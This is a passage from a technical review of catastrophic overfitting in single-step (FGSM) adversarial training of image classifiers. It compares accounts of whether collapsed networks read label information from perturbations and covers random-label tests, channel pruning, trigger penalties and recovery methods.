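$$x_{\text{random}}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{\text{random}})\big)$$

They then counted how often the network predicted the random label, which gives the random-label FGSM accuracy. With ten classes, the random label matches the image's true class about one time in ten. FGSM also pushes the prediction away from the label it is given, so a normal network should score below 10%.

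The networks were ResNet-18s that He and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM for 100 epochs. To make the collapse reliable, they used no random start and no weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. The network collapsed in epoch 23 at 8/255 and in epoch 10 at 16/255. Random-label FGSM accuracy then rose to a peak of about 40% at 8/255 and more than 90% at 16/255. These figures are for training images, and test images gave similar results.

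Images that were randomly assigned their own class would contribute about 10 points to each score if the network classified them all correctly. The other 30 points at 8/255 would then mean that the perturbation imposed a wrong label on about a third of the remaining images. At 16/255, the same calculation gives almost nine in ten.

The result at 16/255 is very hard to reconcile with the view that the perturbation is meaningless. With the same photograph and network, changing only the label supplied to the attack changes the prediction to match that label. For example, the network predicts "truck" when given a perturbation computed to make "truck" less likely. At the usual budget of 8/255, however, about two-thirds of the wrong-label perturbations failed to produce their label. He and colleagues suggest that a larger budget embeds stronger self-information, making it easier to recognise.

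The test is less informative about why networks collapse. He and colleagues argue that self-fitting could be a primary cause, but in their runs random-label FGSM accuracy rose gradually with further training, whereas PGD accuracy fell abruptly. A network might lose its robustness for some other reason, such as a highly curved loss, and only then learn to use the label information in the perturbations. He and colleagues tested only one checkpoint per epoch, which is too infrequent to show which change came first if the collapse was as quick as the one Pan measured.

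### Lengthening the step

He and colleagues also tested how a network trained at 16/255 responded to perturbations of increasing size on one random test image, a deer. They ran ten FGSM attacks on the image, one for each label, and gradually increased the step size while tracking the probability of the supplied label. With short steps, the perturbation worked as an attack and could make the network misclassify the deer. As the step approached the full budget, the supplied label became the likely prediction, whether it was right or wrong.

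The probability again fell and then rose when a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, was tested on an image of a car. Only the correct label's probability can fall far at first, because the nine wrong labels start with low probabilities.

A made-up example shows how a perturbation can lower a label's score at first and then raise it. Suppose that moving a fraction k of the way along the step changes the score of the supplied label by 10k² − 6k. The initial slope is −6, so FGSM steps in this direction to lower the score. The score falls by 0.9 at k = 0.3, but it returns to its starting value at k = 0.6 and is 4 points higher at the full step. If the other scores do not change, the full step multiplies the odds in favour of the label by about 55. Beyond k = 0.3 the slope has the opposite sign from the initial slope, which is the kind of reversal that Na and colleagues measured.

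The same curve would explain the errors that Kim and colleagues found partway along the FGSM step. The two groups differ over the endpoint, which He and colleagues treat as a signal the network has learned to recognise, not just an attack that has gone too far.

The sweep covers only one image for each network, so it illustrates the pattern but does not establish how common it is. The random-label test supports the endpoint behaviour across the whole dataset. Measurements by Kim and colleagues and by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli support the dip before the endpoint for the correct label. None of these studies averaged the whole curve for wrong labels.

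Varying the step length during training may not stop a network from learning to recognise the perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues recommended random budgets because they found that a fixed budget made the network robust only at that exact value. But the network in which they found label leaking was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images at all four budgets they tested, from 2/255 to 16/255, so it had apparently learned to recognise perturbations of many sizes.

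### A channel that responds to the perturbation

If a network uses the image and the perturbation as separate sources of information, it might process them in different places. He et al. looked for this in the first layer of ResNet-18, which applies 64 filters to the image, each producing one output channel. They were following up on a noise-amplifying filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found in a much smaller network.

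He and colleagues fed all the FGSM training examples through the first layer and measured how much each channel's output varied, assuming that a channel with more variance carries more information. After the collapse, the variance of the top few channels was much higher, while many other channels had almost none and were in effect dead. The filter weights of the high-variance channels also tended to have high variance, which He and colleagues take as a sign that these channels respond to fine-grained detail.

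They then removed the highest-variance channel from a collapsed network trained at 8/255, and its accuracy on FGSM examples fell from 99.3% to 13.0%. Removing the highest-variance channel from a network that had not collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy only from 50.0% to 47.4%.

Clean accuracy in the collapsed network changed by just 0.4 points, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction. He and colleagues write in the text that it rose from 75.9% to 76.3%, but their table shows it falling by the same amount. The text is probably right, because the same row of the table shows PGD accuracy falling by 2.2 points from 0.1%, which is impossible.

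He and colleagues call this division of labour channel differentiation and conclude that the removed channel recognised self-information. The effect is strikingly large, but gradient masking could produce much the same result. If the channel detects no labels and only distorts the gradient so badly that FGSM's perturbations become harmless, removing it would restore a useful gradient, much as it did in that smaller network, and FGSM would cause errors again.

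Testing the pruned network on perturbations computed from the intact one could distinguish the two explanations. Removing the channel would lower accuracy on these perturbed images if the channel recognises labels, but not if it only distorts gradients. He and colleagues report re-evaluating FGSM accuracy after pruning, which normally means computing new perturbations. Repeating the random-label test on the pruned network would also help. For now, the random-label result makes their interpretation plausible, though the network they pruned was trained at 8/255, where the supplied label controlled a minority of predictions.

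The WideResNet results were less clear. The network collapsed sooner than ResNet-18, in epoch 15 at 8/255 and epoch 4 at 16/255, and its random-label FGSM accuracy also rose quickly afterwards. Removing the top channel from the collapsed network lowered FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points, from 99.5%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points, from 79.2%. In the network that had not collapsed, the same operation lowered accuracy by between 16 and 20 points on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples alike. The WideResNet's first layer has only 16 channels, so each matters more, and the collapsed network evidently also used its top channel to classify clean images. Still, removing that channel reduced FGSM accuracy far more than clean accuracy, as in ResNet-18.

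Both networks were trained without a random start or weight decay. Weight decay discourages the large weights that a dominant filter needs, so a single decisive channel might be less common in ordinary training, even if networks trained that way also learn to use the perturbation.

He and colleagues found that collapse can also occur with multi-step attacks. They trained ResNet-18 at 16/255 on PGD examples with two to six steps and various step sizes. When each step was 12/255 or longer, more steps did not prevent collapse. This complicates Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that multi-step perturbations are too varied to recognise, because a few very long steps may be nearly as predictable as one. But He and colleagues give no random-label results for these runs, so it is unknown whether the networks had learned to use the label.

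### A backdoor that nobody planted

A network that follows a faint signal rather than the photograph resembles a network with a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and giving them all one chosen label. The trained network handles ordinary images normally but assigns that label to any image containing the trigger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that a collapsed network has learned such triggers from FGSM.

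Zhao and colleagues draw a closer comparison with unlearnable examples, which are images perturbed to stop others from training on them. Every image gets a faint perturbation and keeps its correct label. A network trained on these images learns the perturbations and fails on clean images. In one of their tests, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation of 6/255 for each class reached only 10.05% accuracy on clean images, no better than guessing. With weaker perturbations, clean accuracy stays close to normal. They see catastrophic overfitting as a version of this with weak triggers, which would explain why collapsed networks still classify most clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

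The triggers in an unlearnable dataset are perturbations that someone chooses before training starts. But in FGSM training, the network's own gradients determine the perturbations, so the weights that respond to a trigger also help to produce it, and the weights and the trigger can both change with every update.

#### The class-wise trigger and the penalty

Zhao and colleagues propose that the FGSM perturbations for each class share a component that distinguishes them from those for other classes. They call it a universal class-distinguishable trigger. Averaging the perturbations for many images of a class should preserve what they have in common and cancel the rest. For each class t they therefore keep a running average $m_t$, which they update with every batch:

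$$m_t\ \leftarrow\ 0.9\,m_t+0.1\,\bar{s}_t$$

Here $\bar{s}_t$ is the mean of the gradient signs s over the images of class t in the batch. They then add a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{aux}}=-\alpha\,\lVert s-m_t\rVert_2$$

The minus sign means that training lowers the total loss by moving each perturbation away from its class average. If the network depends on a shared trigger, this should stop the trigger from forming.

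They tested the penalty with two training methods. One was FGSM-RS, the random-start method of Wong and colleagues. The other, FGSM-MEP, starts each attack from an accumulated record of perturbations from earlier epochs and also discourages the network's output from changing between the starting point and the final example. The budget on CIFAR-10 was 16/255. For ResNet-18, the networks at the end of training scored as follows:

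| Dataset | Method | Penalty | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS | No | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS | Yes | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-MEP | No | 88.07% | 80.03% | 11.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-MEP | Yes | 59.69% | 42.02% | 37.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS | No | 39.40% | 47.41% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS | Yes | 48.70% | 22.58% | 16.57% |
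| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-MEP | No | 67.40% | 54.74% | 1.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-MEP | Yes | 42.69% | 25.20% | 20.76% |

All four runs without the penalty collapsed, and none with it did. Zhao and colleagues got the same result with a second network, PreActResNet-18. The penalty made FGSM work as an attack again, since accuracy under FGSM ended well below clean accuracy in every case. But robustness remained modest, with the penalised networks' accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 14.76% for FGSM-RS and 22.19% for FGSM-MEP.

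The runs without the penalty support the backdoor account less. On CIFAR-10, both collapsed networks were less accurate on FGSM examples of test images than on clean ones, so the supposed trigger gave no net benefit. On CIFAR-100, the FGSM-RS network was 47.41% accurate on FGSM examples and 39.40% on clean images, but it reached 52.36% on images with only the initial random perturbation, which contains no label information. The network may have become used to noisy images. Higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on clean ones therefore does not by itself prove label leaking. The random-label test is better evidence because noise cannot make the network predict a label drawn at random.

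These numbers also weaken an argument by He and colleagues, who hold that a collapsed network would classify clean images well if it treated FGSM examples like clean images, and that at 16/255 it does not. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, collapsed networks reached 80.80% and 88.07% accuracy on clean images at that budget. Those accuracies are below what ordinary training achieves, but not low enough to rule out a network that mostly uses the photograph.

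#### Problems with the trigger account

The most serious difficulty comes from Zhao and colleagues' own plots. They compared the distributions of the perturbations for different classes in a network at epoch 5, before the collapse, and at epoch 20, after it. They used two-dimensional maps and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much one distribution must move to match another. The classes were clearly separate before the collapse but overlapped afterwards, with a distance of 0.

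A trigger that distinguishes the classes should separate them more as the network comes to rely on it, but the perturbations for different classes overlap. Zhao and colleagues interpret this overlap as a sign that a new pathway through the network now dominates the gradients. That may be so, but it does not explain how the pathway could recognise a class from perturbations that look alike for every class. For FGSM-MEP, they acknowledge that the triggers contribute "only marginally" to the perturbations. They also found that perturbations for images of the same class resemble each other less under FGSM training than under PGD training, even though PGD training does not usually collapse.

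The signal may be specific to each image. The same pattern could then indicate "cat" on one photograph and "ship" on another, and the perturbations for a class would have little in common. This explanation fits the random-label test, which requires the network to distinguish ten perturbations of one image but doesn't require similarity between images. It would be compatible with He and colleagues' account but would weaken the case for a class-wise trigger. Alternatively, the perturbations for a class may still share a small component that the distances and maps are too coarse to detect.

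The penalty on the perturbations might prevent collapse simply by changing the network's gradients in general. GradAlign, which penalizes low gradient alignment, also prevents collapse and does not involve classes or triggers. A useful control would push each perturbation away from a random pattern, or from the average for a different class. If that prevented collapse equally well, the class-wise component could not be the reason the original penalty works.

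It is also unclear how the penalty acts on the weights. As Zhao and colleagues write it, the penalty depends on the network only through the sign of the gradient, and the sign function passes no training signal back to the weights. They presumably used a smooth substitute for the sign, but their equations do not include one, and the choice of substitute could affect what the penalty suppresses.

Extracting a trigger from one collapsed network and using it to make another collapse would be more convincing evidence. Zhao and colleagues leave this to future work. The closest result is from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who induced collapses with class patterns, but they designed the patterns themselves rather than extracting them from a network.

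There is some direct evidence that perturbations can carry a label from one image to another. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that, after a collapse, the label information of certain images transfers to other images and makes the network much more likely to predict the intended label. This supports the kind of shared signal that Zhao and colleagues propose, but only for some images. If most perturbations work only on the image that produced them, the classes could still overlap almost completely in Zhao and colleagues' plots.

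## Whether a collapsed network ignores the perturbation or relies on it

The disagreement is partly because "meaningless" can stand for at least four claims about a one-step perturbation in a collapsed network. Each claim can be true while another is false, so each needs its own test.

| Claim about the perturbation | Test | Result after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| It does not raise the loss | Compare loss or accuracy with and without it (both sides) | True for most images |
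| It does not follow features of the data | Measure its overlap with patterns added to the images (Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues) | True for those patterns |
| It tells the network nothing about the label | Compute it from a random label and check whether the prediction follows (He and colleagues) | False at 16/255, partly false at 8/255 |
| Training on it produces no robustness | Track PGD accuracy as training continues (both sides) | Usually true, though some runs recover |

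The two sides agree about the loss and largely about robustness, but they disagree about the label. The researchers who call the perturbations meaningless did not test their claim about the label. Pan's term "no-op" seems to cover all four claims, but none of the evidence for it concerns the label.

A perturbation can be unrelated to the data and still reveal the label. Suppose training adds a faint checkerboard to every picture of a cat and its negative to every picture of a dog. Photographs contain almost no trace of such a pattern, so a test for overlap with the features of cats and dogs would find none. Yet a network could distinguish the two classes by the checkerboard alone. A fine checkerboard also lies at high frequencies, where Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' perturbations moved after the collapse. Their result is therefore compatible both with a perturbation that reveals nothing about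 the label and with one that reveals it completely.

### Harmless perturbations and helpful ones

A perturbation that fails to raise the loss may leave the network's answer alone or improve it. The difference is easy to see in the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step, and suppose that two networks, A and B, have these margins on the same image:

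$$m_A(t)=2-12t+12t^2,\qquad m_B(t)=2-12t+14t^2 .$$

In both networks, the margin starts at 2 with a slope of −12, so a linear approximation predicts a margin of −10 at the full step, which would be a confident error. In network A, the margin dips to −1 halfway along and then returns to 2, so the full step leaves it unchanged. In network B, it dips to −0.57 and ends at 4, so the full step makes the network more confident in the right answer.

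Most of the measurements behind the "meaningless" view would barely distinguish networks A and B. Both have the same gradient at the image and make errors partway along the step, from about t = 0.21 to 0.79 in A and from 0.23 to 0.63 in B. A multi-step attack could defeat either one. However, with only two classes, the full step leaves A's loss at 0.127 but lowers B's from 0.127 to 0.018.

Accuracy is a cruder measure, because both networks classify this image correctly with and without the full step. The networks can differ in accuracy only on an image they initially get wrong. If both curves start 3 points lower, at −1, network A still misclassifies the image at the full step, while B's margin rises to 1 and B classifies it correctly. Accuracy on FGSM examples exceeds clean accuracy only if the perturbation corrects more mistakes than it causes.

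Clean images that the network already misclassifies seem to matter. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) links catastrophic overfitting to "label flipping", in which adversarial examples lose much of their effect, and finds a strong connection between label flipping and adversarial examples made from misclassified images. But a perturbation may correct a misclassified image simply because the step goes past the region of errors, so the correction does not show that the network has learned to recognise perturbations.

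Steps that lower the loss also appear before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear when the network is only slightly distorted. Once the loss has begun to curve, one would expect a few steps to lower it by chance. If the network had learned to use the label in the perturbation, the loss should fall for most images, and for wrong labels too.

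### Accuracy on clean, noisy and attacked images

Published results vary widely on whether the perturbation makes a collapsed network more accurate. In the table below, the networks of Zhao and colleagues were trained with FGSM-RS, and "noise only" means the image with the random starting perturbation but no FGSM step.

| Study | Network | Dataset | Budget | Clean | Noise only | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
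| He and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.9% | not reported | 99.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 80.80% | 83.16% | 76.62% |
| Zhao and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 81.22% | 80.56% | 80.33% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 39.40% | 52.36% | 47.41% |
| Zhao and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 50.30% | 51.80% | 50.00% |

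The network of He and colleagues almost certainly gets label information from the perturbation. A ResNet-18 trained without attacks classifies about 94% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so we wouldn't expect their network to reach 99.3% from the photographs alone. This assumes the 99.3% was measured on test images, as the modest clean and PGD accuracies in the same comparison suggest. The random-label test independently supports the same conclusion.

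By contrast, the three accuracies of Zhao and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 are within one point of each other on CIFAR-10 and within two on CIFAR-100. This is roughly what one would expect if the network ignored the perturbation. The perturbation might still correct the predictions for some images and spoil them for as many others, but nothing in these figures suggests that the network depends on it.

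FGSM-RS adds its step to noise, so accuracy on noisy images is a fairer baseline for it. If Zhao and colleagues' FGSM test also starts from noise, the step lowers accuracy relative to that baseline in all four of their networks, by 0.2 to 6.5 points. The label-dependent part of the perturbation therefore does not raise overall accuracy on test images.

On training images, however, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on FGSM examples was comparable to or higher than clean accuracy. Some of what the network learns about perturbations may be tied to the images it trained on. Zhao and colleagues also allow that a collapsed network could classify an FGSM example either by combining a pathway for the attack with a pathway for the image or by using the image pathway alone. The second possibility is close to the view that the perturbation is meaningless, even though their paper argues for hidden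 triggers.

The simplest reading is that each side is right about some networks. The network studied by He et al. relies on the perturbation, and the PreActResNet-18 studied by Zhao et al. probably makes little use of it, although both have lost their robustness to PGD.

### Why the networks might differ

The budget alone cannot explain the difference. In He and colleagues' experiments, a larger budget made the network much more likely to follow a random label. Zhao and colleagues used twice the budget at which He and colleagues measured 99.3%, so on that basis their networks should have gained more from the perturbation, but on CIFAR-10 they gained nothing.

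The attack's starting point is a better candidate. He and colleagues used no random start, so the attack always computed its gradient at the clean image. If the weights change little between two visits to an image, the attack produces almost the same perturbation both times. With a random start, the attack computes its gradient at a different point each time. After a collapse, gradients at neighbouring points have little in common, so the attack can produce quite different perturbations for the same image and label, which should be harder to learn.

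Clipping also weakens the pattern. If the noise is uniform within the budget and the step is as long as the budget, each pixel value still changes in the direction of the gradient's sign, but half of the values change by less than ε, and the average change is 0.75ε. The sign of each change still depends on the label, but the signal is weaker than in plain FGSM, where every value changes by ε.

A random start may also interrupt a collapse before the network has learned to use the label. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that once a collapse has begun, the random start helps training find a working attack direction, so the network can recover. To test this, the researchers removed the random start and trained on PGD examples for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. This also worked, and they concluded that the ability to recover matters more than the random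 start. Recovery becomes less likely late in training, especially at a low learning rate.

He et al. found that random-label accuracy kept rising for some time after the collapse, so two collapsed networks may differ simply because one has spent longer in that state. Wong et al. note that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs affect whether FGSM training fails, which makes results from different training schedules hard to compare.

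He and colleagues trained without weight decay, which might also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average, which weight decay should restrain. But when they added an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the networks still lost their robustness late in training. Weight decay might therefore limit how strongly a network responds to the perturbation without preventing the collapse. Zhao and colleagues do not state how much weight decay they used in their main runs, so we cannot tell whether it does by comparing the two studies.

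All of these explanations are guesses until someone varies the settings one at a time. Researchers could train the same network with and without a random start, and with and without weight decay, then run the random-label test on each version. The clearest evidence so far that networks use the label comes from training with neither a random start nor weight decay, so it may not apply to FGSM-RS.

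### Low clean accuracy and the effect of noise

He and colleagues' argument from low clean accuracy depends on the baseline. Clean accuracy after a collapse is well below the roughly 94% of ordinary training, but robust networks also have lower clean accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' collapsed network was 85.6% accurate on clean images at 8/255, compared with 80.9% for a network trained with PGD. At 16/255, the collapsed network was 76.3% accurate and the PGD network 68.0%. In He and colleagues' own network, clean accuracy was 75.2% before the collapse and 75.9% after it. If a network is no longer trained against a real attack from partway through training, it might recover only part of the lost clean accuracy by the end.

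Pan reports clean accuracies above 92% for two collapsed runs of a more elaborate method. These figures are weak evidence here because that method also trains directly on clean images.

Clean accuracy may also be low because the network has adapted to noise, as Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 may have done on CIFAR-100. Every training image carried a fine-grained perturbation, so a clean image would differ from the training images by lacking that texture, whether or not the texture carried information about the class.

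This dependence on noise seems to come with the collapse. Zhao and colleagues trained four FGSM-RS networks, and at the checkpoint where each was most robust to PGD-10, noise changed its accuracy by less than a quarter of a point. By the end of training, noise raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by 13 points. It changed the accuracy of the other three networks by only −0.7 to +2.4 points, so a missing texture cannot be a general explanation for low clean accuracy.

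He and colleagues' argument therefore refutes the strict claim that a collapsed network treats clean and perturbed images alike, but it does not show that the network needs the label information in the perturbation. A network can rely on the presence of a perturbation without using that information, a possibility that neither side's account clearly allows for.

### Features shared between classes

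Low clean accuracy shows only roughly what the network still uses from the photographs. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) examined this more directly by measuring how much a network uses features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

The last layer of a network computes the score for class i by multiplying each feature $g_j$ by a weight $W_{ij}$ and adding the products. Wei and colleagues kept the products separate, which gives a list of how much each feature contributes to the class:

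$$A_i=(g_1W_{i1},\ \dots,\ g_nW_{in}).$$

They averaged these lists over adversarial versions of the test images in each class and then compared the classes:

$$\text{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(\cos(A_i,A_j),\,0\big).$$

CAS stands for class attribution similarity. A high score means the network uses many of the same features for different classes. With ten classes the sum has 90 terms, so it cannot exceed 90.

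Under multi-step training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the score was 16.7 at epoch 10 and 25.6 when the network was most robust. It fell to 9.0 by the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Single-step training also built up shared features at first, but after the collapse the score fell to 2.1, an average of 0.02 per pair of classes. Ordinary training also gives much lower scores than adversarial training, although Wei and colleagues measured its scores on clean images.

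This result supports Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' claim that a collapsed network abandons features it had learned for robustness. It is useful because it comes from ordinary CIFAR-10, without added patterns. But it does not show whether the network uses the label in the perturbation, because a network that had gone back to the easy features of the photographs would have a low score, and one that relied on a separate signal for each class might too.

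The score is also hard to interpret after a collapse because it measures contributions to the correct class on adversarial examples, for which a collapsed network usually predicts a different class. Computing the score on FGSM examples, which the network classifies accurately, would be more informative.

Wei and colleagues suggest that forgetting shared features is a mechanism behind catastrophic overfitting, but three checkpoints are too few to show whether the forgetting or the overfitting came first. A large loss of shared features also does not always cause a collapse. A network given multi-step training at 16/255 ended with a score of 8.4 and still had 28.1% robust accuracy.

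### Could overshooting explain the random-label result?

The random-label test is the best evidence that some networks use the label, but a sceptic could argue that it only shows FGSM overshooting on a curved surface. In network B above, a step that should have lowered the margin raised it, and perhaps the same thing happens for whichever label the attack receives.

Whether this works depends on the kind of curve. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cat as either "cat" or "ship". Let s be the cat score minus the ship score, with s = 1 on the clean image, and let v be the amount of some fine-grained pattern in the image, as a fraction of the perturbation budget from −1 to 1. FGSM moves v in the direction that should lower s when given the label "cat", and in the opposite direction when given "ship".

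Suppose first that the surface curves upward on both sides:

$$s=1+2v+6v^2 .$$

The slope at v = 0 is positive, so a step computed with the label "cat" moves v to −1. There s = 5, and the network predicts "cat" with more confidence. A step computed with the label "ship" moves v to 1, where s = 9, and the network still predicts "cat". Because the curvature adds 6 to the score at both ends, the overshoot strengthens the correct prediction but cannot make the network predict "ship".

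Now suppose that the surface bends in opposite ways on the two sides:

$$s=1+2v-6v^3 .$$

Using the label "cat", FGSM again moves v to −1, where s = 5 and the network predicts "cat". But using the label "ship", it moves v to 1, where s = −3 and the network predicts "ship". As in He and colleagues' test, the network now predicts the label that FGSM used to compute the perturbation.

Overshooting can therefore produce the random-label result only on a surface with a very particular shape. With ten classes, the perturbations point in more than two directions, so simple upward curves could be enough. Even then, each class's score would have to rise more than the others along the step computed from that class's label. If the curves were unrelated to the labels, the prediction would match a random label only about one time in ten, far less often than He and colleagues found at 16/255.

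In the second example, the sign of v depends on the label and determines the prediction. The sign can fairly be called a code, even though FGSM produces it by overshooting. The two explanations describe the same surface, but how it got that shape remains to be explained.

A plausible reason is that the training loss falls if a step computed from the correct label ends where the network predicts that label. However, training never pairs a photograph of a cat with a perturbation computed from "ship". If such a perturbation makes the network predict "ship", something the network learned from photographs of ships must also apply to photographs of cats. This is hard to explain if the network has only learned a separate curve around each training image.

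The case is weaker at 8/255, where most wrong-label perturbations failed to produce their label. Many of FGSM's failures at that budget may be due to overshooting, without any general code.

#### A signal that depends on the photograph

A small change to the second example also shows how a network could use perturbations that look alike for every class. Suppose that for half of the photographs, chosen without regard to class, the curve is reversed:

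$$s=1-2v+6v^3 .$$

For these photographs, the label "cat" gives v = 1 and "ship" gives v = −1, and the network again predicts the supplied label. Across the whole dataset, each label now produces v = 1 half the time and v = −1 the other half. The perturbations for the two classes therefore have identical distributions, but the network can still recover the label by combining v with the photograph, which determines which curve applies.

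The overlap that Zhao and colleagues observed could therefore be consistent with He and colleagues' result. Zhao and colleagues also found that predictions for images of the same class were much more alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the perturbations were not more alike. A signal that depends on the photograph would produce both results. But the predictions may be alike only because the network classifies most FGSM examples correctly, so this is weak evidence for such a signal.

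### More direct controls

One control is to train a separate classifier on the perturbations alone. If it could predict the label, the perturbations would contain label information. But it would fail in the last example, where the label depends on the perturbation and the photograph together. Even if it succeeded, the collapsed network might not use that information. In Zhao and colleagues' plots, the perturbations of different classes were easiest to separate before the collapse, when FGSM still lowered the network's accuracy.

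A better version would have the separate classifier predict a random label from both the photograph and a perturbation computed from that label. The photograph alone would contain no information about the label, but it could help the classifier interpret the perturbation. Comparing this classifier's accuracy with the collapsed network's random-label accuracy would show how much of the available information the network uses.

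Changing each pixel value by +ε or −ε at random would test whether the network only needs a familiar texture. These perturbations would be the same size as a full FGSM perturbation but would not depend on the label or the network's gradients. The closest existing result is the accuracy Zhao and colleagues report on noisy images, but if their noise is uniform within the budget, its typical overall length is only about 58% of that of a full FGSM perturbation.

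*Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), an earlier paper by three of Zhao's team, reports that adversarial perturbations had limited ability to fool collapsed networks once the researchers added random noise to the input. Repeating the random-label test with added noise would show whether noise also weakens the label signal. If it does, a random start during training would probably make the signal harder to learn.

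The clearest way to distinguish the accounts would be to apply perturbations computed on one image or network to another. Zhao and colleagues' class-wise trigger should still work when copied to another image, whereas a signal that depends on the original image should mostly fail. The 2025 work on label information elimination found that such transfer does occur for certain images. In the account by He and colleagues, the signal depends on the weights of one network, so a perturbation computed on one collapsed network should affect the predictions of another much less if the two started from different random weights.

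## Whether the perturbations keep any use once the network has collapsed

A perturbation that reveals the label may still be useless for making a network robust. After a collapse, single-step training often runs for dozens of epochs without restoring resistance to PGD, although Kim and colleagues saw one network recover temporarily before it collapsed permanently. Several groups have tried to restore robustness to collapsed networks, and their results help show whether the one-step attack itself is no longer useful or the network has reached a state in which that attack cannot work.

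### Recovery within a few batches

The evidence that a random start can help a network recover from a collapse comes from *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, which compared two 30-epoch runs of FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10. When robustness was measured once per epoch, one run stayed robust throughout and the other collapsed at around epoch 26. Measurements every ten batches over the last five epochs showed that the successful run had also lost its robustness suddenly, but regained it almost at once. That network trained only on one-step perturbations, so these can still undo a collapse that has just begun.

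Such recoveries are unreliable. The researchers also trained FGSM-RS with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule that cuts the learning rate at epochs 50 and 75, and every run collapsed by epoch 70. A better starting point does not guarantee recovery either. When He and colleagues started each FGSM step from a perturbation found by seven-step PGD, with a budget of 16/255, the network sometimes regained its robustness but eventually collapsed for good. However, Wang et al. (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report that blending adversarial examples in proportions that depend on how well they work against the current network can help an overfitted network return to effective training.

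A short spell of PGD training is more dependable. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, the program measured PGD accuracy on a batch of validation images every 20 training batches. If accuracy had dropped by more than 10 points since the last check, the program trained on ten-step PGD examples for the next 20 batches and then went back to FGSM-RS. The table gives results at 8/255 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

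| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12 |
| FGSM-RS with spells of PGD | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28 |
| PGD throughout | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166 |

A network could in principle recover by overfitting to PGD in turn. To check for this, the researchers attacked a network immediately after it recovered. It kept 39.41% accuracy under the 50-step attack, 41.05% under Carlini-Wagner (C&W) and 38.68% under FAB, so the recovered robustness was not specific to PGD.

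They infer from the speed of recovery that a collapsed network is "fundamentally different from an ordinary non-robust model". This is plausible, but they did not give an ordinarily trained network the same 20 batches of PGD for comparison. They also intervened very early. Pan measured a steep fall lasting 75 batches, so a program that checks every 20 batches would often intervene before the fall was complete. A network that had spent 20 epochs in the collapsed state might need much longer to recover.

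False alarms may have triggered some of the periods of PGD training. If the validation batches contained 128 images, as the training batches did, chance alone would produce a 10-point drop in about one check in 20, or roughly once per epoch. The extra PGD training could then have prevented some collapses as well as reversed others.

### Removing a channel and continuing to train

He and colleagues temporarily restored a collapsed network's robustness without using a stronger attack. They took the ResNet-18 from their pruning test, which still had no robustness to PGD after losing its dominant channel, and resumed plain FGSM training. Robustness to PGD returned quickly and lasted for some epochs, then disappeared in a second collapse.

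This is strong evidence that the one-step attack can become useful again, because the attack was the same before and after the repair. In the original run, it produced no lasting robustness once the network had collapsed. After one channel was removed, the attack caused errors again and the network learned to resist it. The experiment does not show whether the channel had detected label information or distorted the gradient, since removing it would help in either case. The second collapse suggests that other parts of the network can take over the channel's role.

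He et al. did not try removing a different channel, so any large enough disturbance might have worked. Other evidence suggests that the damage extends well beyond the first layer. Lin et al. (2024) report in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that eliminating what they call pseudo-robust shortcuts partially restores robustness in a collapsed network. Pan restored the most-changed blocks of weights in a collapsed network to their earlier values. PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring a random selection of the same size gave 1.0%.

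These findings are compatible with the single-channel result. One channel may determine whether FGSM can find errors, while the features that made the network robust are spread across many layers. If so, removing the channel could not restore those features by itself, but it would allow training to rebuild them.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

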